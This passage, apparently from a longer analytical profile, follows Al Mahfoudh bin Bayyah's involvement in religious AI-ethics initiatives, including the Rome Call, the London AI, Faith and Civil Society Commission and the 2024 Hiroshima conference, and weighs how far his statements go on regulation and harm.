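He took the limit on innovation from a saying of the Prophet Muhammad: "There should be no harm and no reciprocation of harm." Muslim jurists treat this as a general maxim of law, and he applied it to AI in three ways. Lawmakers and regulators must set standards that prevent harm to individuals and societies. People must restrain their desire for wealth when pursuing it "under the pretext of development and discovery" harms others. Researchers should be free from interference as long as their work harms nobody.

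The maxim therefore protects research as well as restricting it. It also gives governments a role, whereas a purely moral appeal would leave everything to the developer's conscience. People with no religious belief can accept its reasoning too, because they can agree that preventing harm is a good reason for a law.

It is less helpful in hard cases, where a system benefits many people and harms some, as in Gil's example of image-recognition software. Weisz came closer to a test when he wrote that people accept an invention's risks "if appropriate safeguards exist to prevent consequential harm". But neither man said how likely or how serious a harm must be before a regulator should step in.

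Abdallah bin Bayyah's 2019 speech at the Vatican suggests what he would count as harm. He listed five values that Islamic law protects: religion, life, intellect, property, and honour and family. The worries about AI that Murgia heard from him fit this list fairly well. He feared that misinformation would divide societies and that mass data collection would threaten privacy and dignity. He also asked who would be responsible for an AI system's mistakes, and whether people might suffocate inside their own creation, like silkworms.

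By October 2025 he was calling for religious leaders, scientists, technical experts and policymakers to draw up a global ethical framework for AI together, according to Gulf Today's *UAE Council for Fatwa chairman seeks global ethical framework for artificial intelligence* (2025).

### Is a voluntary text enough?

The joint declaration is separate from the Rome Call, although Sankibayeva's account conflates the two. According to the RenAIssance Foundation, representatives of the three promoting organisations issued the declaration, so it represents the Forum's position more directly than the Call does. It prioritises two rules, "Do no harm" and "Leave no one behind". It states that "voluntary regulation is insufficient for the pace and scale of technological progress" and asks for international regulation to promote transparency and compliance with ethical principles.

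The religious leaders signed a voluntary text on the same day that their organisations declared voluntary regulation inadequate. The two positions are compatible, since the Call says that "in some cases, legal regulations" are indispensable, but the declaration goes further by treating binding rules as a general need. Periódico Avenida's report of the ceremony mentioned hopes for a "Paris" of new technologies, a reference to the climate agreement.

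The declaration gives critics of the Call a standard to hold it to. An unsigned web article, also titled *Rome Call for AI Ethics*, objects that the Call has no enforcement mechanisms, penalties or audits. It quotes Benanti's reply that the Call is "an offer of value" and "not about evaluation or compliance". An earlier piece, in the Catholic Herald in 2020, complained that the Call and its launch conference made even potentially cataclysmic risks sound dull.

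In a fuller defence, Ciucci accepts that rules are necessary but argues that an ethics made only of restrictions works like a bitter medicine, which people stop taking as soon as they can. He argues that companies need a goal they want to reach, and that religions can help supply one. Benanti puts more weight on law than his reply to critics suggests. At a Vatican conference in June 2024, he said that AI would "require not only reflection but also regulation", as reported in Religion News Service's *Vatican conference ponders who really holds the power of AI* (2024).

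These are good reasons to have a voluntary text, but not to rely on one. If the promoters are right that both a voluntary text and laws are needed, the Call should be judged by whether it changes what companies do or helps to bring about laws. The ceremony offered little evidence of either. Microsoft and IBM reaffirmed their commitment in general terms, but in the statements quoted in the press release, neither names a product or decision that the Call had changed.

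Unlike the companies, the Forum does not build AI systems, so it has very little to do to meet the principles about reliability and security. It can do more to meet the demand for international regulation, since it has access to governments and could press them for it.

### The Rome Call in 2025 and 2026

By the 2023 ceremony, about two dozen companies and other organisations had joined the Call's original signatories. By 2026, Ciucci counted several dozen digital companies, including Cisco, and more than 200 universities. The Archbishop of Canterbury signed in April 2024. The chipmaker Qualcomm followed in June 2025 and the software company Salesforce in October, according to the RenAIssance Foundation.

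A Rome Summit on AI Ethics, held at the Vatican in October 2025, drew on the Call but included only Christian and Jewish participants, according to Ciucci. Its final statement departed from the Call's tone by calling the signatories "essential judges" of AI's goodness. Ciucci disliked this phrase because he thought it claimed a higher moral status for religions when they should work with others as equals.

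The Call is now one of several Vatican texts on AI. In January 2025 two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a doctrinal note which holds that AI is a tool that performs tasks but does not think (Tornielli, *AI*, 2025). Pope Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis in 2025, devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to AI. It was published on May 25, 2026. At a conference in Rome that day, Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, the Academy's new president, said the Rome Call "finds very strong confirmation today" (RenAIssance Foundation, *AI cannot decide on its own what is right and human*, 2026).

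Earlier that month Leo had also approved a commission to coordinate the Vatican's work on AI, including policies on using AI within the Holy See. The Pontifical Academy for Life is one of the commission's seven members. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, the Vatican's department for social questions, coordinates the commission for its first year.

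## From signing to organising: his work on AI since 2023

After the Vatican ceremony, the Forum's work on AI moved to Britain. On June 15, 2023, more than 40 religious leaders, officials, academics and technologists met at the Palace of Westminster to discuss AI and religion. The speakers included Benanti, the former home secretary Sajid Javid and Rabbi Harris Bor, a barrister. The Faraday Institute's *AI, Ethics & Faith*, a handbook based on the discussions, does not list Al Mahfoudh among the speakers. The Forum's executive director, Zeshan Zafar, chairs the British charity that co-produced the handbook.

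### The London commission

Javid, Bor and Zafar met again in October, a week before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, an international meeting on the risks of advanced AI. Google hosted the October meeting, Javid chaired it, and the Forum and the Pontifical Academy for Life supported it. Thirty leaders from religious and civic groups took part, including Buddhists, Hindus, Sikhs and humanists.

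Nineteen people then signed a letter, published by the British think tank Theos, complaining to Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, that the summit would have "almost no civil society representation beyond several academic institutes". They admitted that religious and civic leaders might not be experts on AI, but argued that these leaders are often the first to notice when something harms a particular community.

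The letter made six points. The signatories wanted governments to use international human rights law to hold AI developers accountable. They wanted more people to share in the technology's benefits, which they said were going mostly to a few firms. They asked for new ethical guidelines and better public knowledge of AI, and they wanted a wider range of groups, especially disabled people, to be heard. They also wanted more attention to harms already happening, such as surveillance, biased algorithms and automated decisions about welfare. Zafar signed for the Forum, but Al Mahfoudh did not sign, so the letter is better evidence of the Forum's position than of his own.

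The AI, Faith and Civil Society Commission was launched in London that December. It was organised by the Good Faith Partnership, a British consultancy led by Russell Rook, who had also signed the letter. The signatories had invited Donelan to speak at the launch, and Saqib Bhatti, a junior minister in her field, spoke there. He promised a "collaborative" approach to AI.

Participants at the launch gave more specific examples of harm than the letter had. Kate Devlin, representing Humanists UK, mentioned the cheap outsourcing of content moderation to developing countries and the mining of materials in places with poor human rights protection. Maria Harb of the charity Stop the Traffik said her organisation used AI to protect women from human trafficking, but that sending targeted advertisements to people at risk raised privacy concerns. Shehadi reported these remarks in *Faith initiative backed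 by Abu Dhabi peace forum* for The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper.

Shehadi also wrote that the Forum wanted to stop big technology companies from steering the debate towards existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, while they raced ahead without constraints. That wording is the newspaper's, not Al Mahfoudh's, and his reported remarks in the interview do not mention existential risk. The October letter is also milder. It said that people often overlooked current harms in favour of longer-term ones, but it also said that AI raised "arguably existential questions" and welcomed Britain's lead in drawing attention to the risks.

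### Did he chair it?

WAM reported in December 2023 that Al Mahfoudh would lead the commission, according to a garbled English version in Bawaba AI's *Abu Dhabi Peace Forum heads committee on faith and artificial intelligence*. Several African news outlets called him its chairman in 2024, but they are weak confirmation because they seem to have relied on the Forum's own press releases. In February, Tanzania's The Citizen, in *Abu Dhabi hosts global forum on integrating virtues in AI*, and Kenya's The Star both called the Faraday Institute the "Varday Institute". In July, two Kenyan outlets called Archbishop Paglia "Bishop Buckleya". Independent reporters would be unlikely to make the same mistakes, which seem to come from translating names back from Arabic.

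The sources closer to the commission do not mention a chairman. Shehadi, who covered the launch and interviewed Al Mahfoudh, identified him only as the Forum's secretary-general. King's College London's *Commissioner, AI Faith & Civil Society Commission*, which records Devlin's appointment in January 2024, names no chair and quotes the commission's description of itself as a group of "senior leaders from faith and civil society institutions around the world".

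He probably held the title. The Forum's publicity used it at two conferences in 2024, and Rook, the commission's main British organiser, took part in both. A false claim would have been awkward in front of Rook. But no known commission document confirms the appointment or describes the chair's duties.

The commission's output is equally hard to find. Its members planned to gather findings for a year and then present them to the British and Emirati governments. WAM reported early meetings with officials in Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's office, but no published findings have surfaced. The Westminster handbook involved many of the same people, but it records a conference held six months before the commission's launch, so it is not a substitute for those findings. The commission did have a website, which its designer described on Webflow as a place to promote the work and let people register their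 interest.

The G20 Interfaith Forum's *The Faith Dimension* includes a list of religious work on AI, which says that by February 2026 the commission had "somewhat faded" and the Good Faith Partnership was continuing the effort under Rook. The list does not mention Al Mahfoudh. It describes the Forum as having partnered with the commission for an event in 2024, a much smaller role than founding or leading it.

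### His interview with The National

Al Mahfoudh made his most distinctive remarks on AI in an interview at the launch. He told Shehadi that the commission was "building bridges of knowledge" between different fields of thought and policymakers, for the benefit of the world's two billion Muslims as well as the UAE. It would work with Emirati universities to teach Muslim communities in the Global South about AI, so they could use it to "serve their communities".

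He told a newspaper that this mattered because many people, "particularly in Islam, reject scientific findings", which is a frank remark for a Muslim religious diplomat. Religious leaders who speak about AI usually argue that engineers need moral guidance. Al Mahfoudh was also saying that believers need to learn from scientists, and he implied more than stated that religious leaders could help because their communities trust them. People who reject evolution may still use chatbots every day, and he gave no figures for how common the rejection of science is or whether it extends to AI.

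He also said that such cooperation could reduce the risk of extremists using AI, though Shehadi's report does not explain how. The Forum's experience in rebutting militants' religious arguments could be useful against propaganda written with AI, but it would be much less useful against extremists who wanted technical help with an attack.

He called the commission a "caravan of faith" and said it would meet representatives of African governments in Mauritania in January 2024 and hold further meetings at the Vatican and in Silicon Valley that year. He went to the Vatican in May, but the report of that visit does not mention the commission. It is unclear whether the other two meetings took place.

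### Davos and Abu Dhabi

In January 2024 he attended the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland. He described the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace's part in the Rome Call and in setting up the London commission, according to *Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace spotlights UAE's vision* (2024), a WAM report in Aletihad. He also joined a closed roundtable, chaired by World Economic Forum founder Klaus Schwab, on how civil society could help countries work together. Nothing in the report suggests that the participants discussed AI.

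WAM reported that he called for a global system to protect human dignity across religious, cultural and ethnic differences, based on equality, justice and respect for diversity. The same article discusses AI ethics, but it presents this call as a general appeal about the world order rather than as his view of AI.

The following month, from February 27 to 29, the Forum held a meeting in Abu Dhabi called "Beyond Values: Towards Integrating Virtues in Artificial Intelligence". It brought together representatives of the British government, the Vatican, the Faraday Institute, the UAE Fatwa Council and an Emirati humanities university. Rook moderated the opening session, and Miles Stacy, an adviser to Sunak, expressed the British government's support.

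The title suggests a distinction between values and virtues. In moral philosophy, a value is something a person considers good, while a virtue is a settled disposition to act well. A company can list honesty among its values without making a system that answers honestly when a lie would please the user. The Faraday Institute handbook had already discussed whether virtue had a role in AI systems, and raised the concern that machine learning is utilitarian by default, meaning that it judges actions only by their results. The press reports from Abu Dhabi do not explain how anyone proposed to give a machine a virtue or test for one.

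Al Mahfoudh's own contribution is hard to identify. The Star reported that the commission, chaired by him, called for religious institutions to take a broad part in developing AI and to enrich public debate and international legislation. The Citizen used nearly the same words to describe the commission's purpose, as WAM had in December. The Star therefore seems to have presented the commission's existing purpose as a new appeal. He presumably agreed with it, but the reports do not quote him.

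### Hiroshima

On May 18, 2024, WAM reported that Al Mahfoudh bin Bayyah had met Archbishop Paglia at the Vatican to prepare for the Hiroshima gathering where leaders of Eastern religions would sign the Rome Call. They discussed extending the Call to "all religions and human philosophies", according to Aletihad's *Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace discusses preparations for conference on AI, religions* (2024). This is the clearest evidence that he helped organise work on AI as well as speak about it.

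WAM also described the conference as part of the Hiroshima AI Process, an AI governance initiative begun by the G7 group of wealthy democracies. Al Mahfoudh was proud that the UAE was the only Arab member of the initiative's group of supporting countries. But *AI Ethics for Peace*, the programme published by the Holy See Press Office, does not mention the G7 initiative. It lists four promoters, all religious bodies: the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Forum, Religions for Peace Japan and the Chief Rabbinate of Israel's interfaith commission.

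The two-day conference began on July 9 with sessions on science, technology and governance that included speakers from Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and the United Nations. Benanti presented an addendum to the Rome Call on generative AI, which treated governing the technology as a continuing process. On July 10, participants heard from a survivor of the atomic bomb and laid wreaths at the city's memorial. Sixteen religious leaders were due to sign the Call, according to the Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024).

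The father and son both had speeches at the Hiroshima conference, which has caused some confusion. Aletihad's *Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace participates in AI ethics conference in Hiroshima* (2024) previewed an opening speech by Al Mahfoudh and gave him one of his father's titles as well as his own. The Vatican's programme assigned that speech to his father, Abdallah bin Bayyah, and the Vatican's press release quotes him. Al Mahfoudh spoke at the closing session.

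His main argument there was that peacemakers should help to shape AI. According to The Star's *Involve peacemakers when developing AI, tech giants urged* (2024), he said that taking part in this work belongs to "the very essence of their civilising mission", because trying to get the most benefit from AI while reducing its dangers is itself a quest for peace.

This is a good reason for peacemakers to take an interest in AI, but a weaker reason for developers to consult them. If every effort to reduce harm counts as peacemaking, then safety engineers and consumer lawyers are peacemakers too. The case would be stronger with an example of something that mediators and clergy know and engineers do not, such as how a rumour turns into violence between neighbours. The reports of the speech contain no such example.

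Al Mahfoudh bin Bayyah claimed that using AI well serves peace, which leaves open the possibility of using it badly. The fullest account, Citizen Digital's *Al-Mahfouz Bin Bayyah from Hiroshima*, has a headline calling AI "the pathway to global peace", but he is not reported as saying that. His warning that there is "no alternative to peace except annihilation" was about war, not about AI escaping human control.

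He renewed the Forum's commitment to the Rome Call and said the Forum was the first institution representing Islam and the Arab world to join. He said the effort aimed to create legislative frameworks, guided by values, that would be a "lighthouse" for developers and help them meet ethical requirements without preventing creativity and innovation. His description emphasises legislation more than the Call does.

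He spent much of the speech on the UAE. Citizen Digital reported that he praised its "unprecedented level of investment" in new technologies, its infrastructure and its laws, and said the country had made AI part of a strategy for world peace. He also quoted its president on the responsible use of emerging technologies.

### 2025 and 2026

Al Mahfoudh has said much less about AI in public since Hiroshima. In October 2025 the Forum and the World Economic Forum held a seminar on AI ethics in Dubai, but the appeal Gulf Today reported came from his father. Al Mahfoudh spoke at the African Union in September 2026 about preventing conflict and countering hate speech, and the WAM report in Al Bayan did not mention AI.

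He returned to the subject at the G20 Interfaith Forum in October 2026. According to Al Bayan, he ended his visit by calling for ethical frameworks to guide modern technology, "foremost" AI, with the active participation of scholars, policymakers and young people. The Arabic word for scholars, *ulama*, can mean scientists or religious scholars, so it is unclear whether he was asking for technical experts, clergy or both. Young people are new among the groups he wants to involve, but the appeal otherwise closely resembles his statements from 2023 and 2024, although AI had changed a great deal since.

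### His position on AI

His statements on AI are mostly about who should take part in decisions about it. He wants religious leaders and peacemakers to join engineers and policymakers, and he wants Muslims in poorer countries to know enough about the technology to use it for their own purposes. He believes that AI should serve peace and that ethics should guide developers without stopping them from innovating. He often mentions human dignity in his speeches, but he has said little about what it requires of an AI system.

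He has not explained what should happen when ethics and innovation conflict. A developer whose profitable system works well for most people but badly for a minority would need to know whether to release it, fix it first or abandon it. Bringing more people into the discussion could improve that decision, especially if some of them belong to the minority. But they would still need a basis for deciding and the power to overrule the company.

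His call for legislative frameworks has the same limitation. The reports mention no specific law, regulator or penalty, and he has not said whether rules should be national or international. They also record no view from him on whether developers should slow down or whether some systems should never be built.

The reports also contain nothing on technical alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its designers intend. The Faraday Institute handbook discusses it and argues that religious traditions can help decide what those goals should be. Al Mahfoudh could easily make the same argument, but there is no record that he has.

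The most surprising omission is military AI. He spoke about war and annihilation at a conference on AI ethics, in a city destroyed by a new weapon, yet neither account of his speech includes a position on autonomous weapons or on using AI to choose targets. The accounts are short and probably come from the Forum's own publicity, so he may have said more than they report. The subject would also be delicate for him, because a serious position would have to apply to governments, including the one whose investment in AI he was praising.
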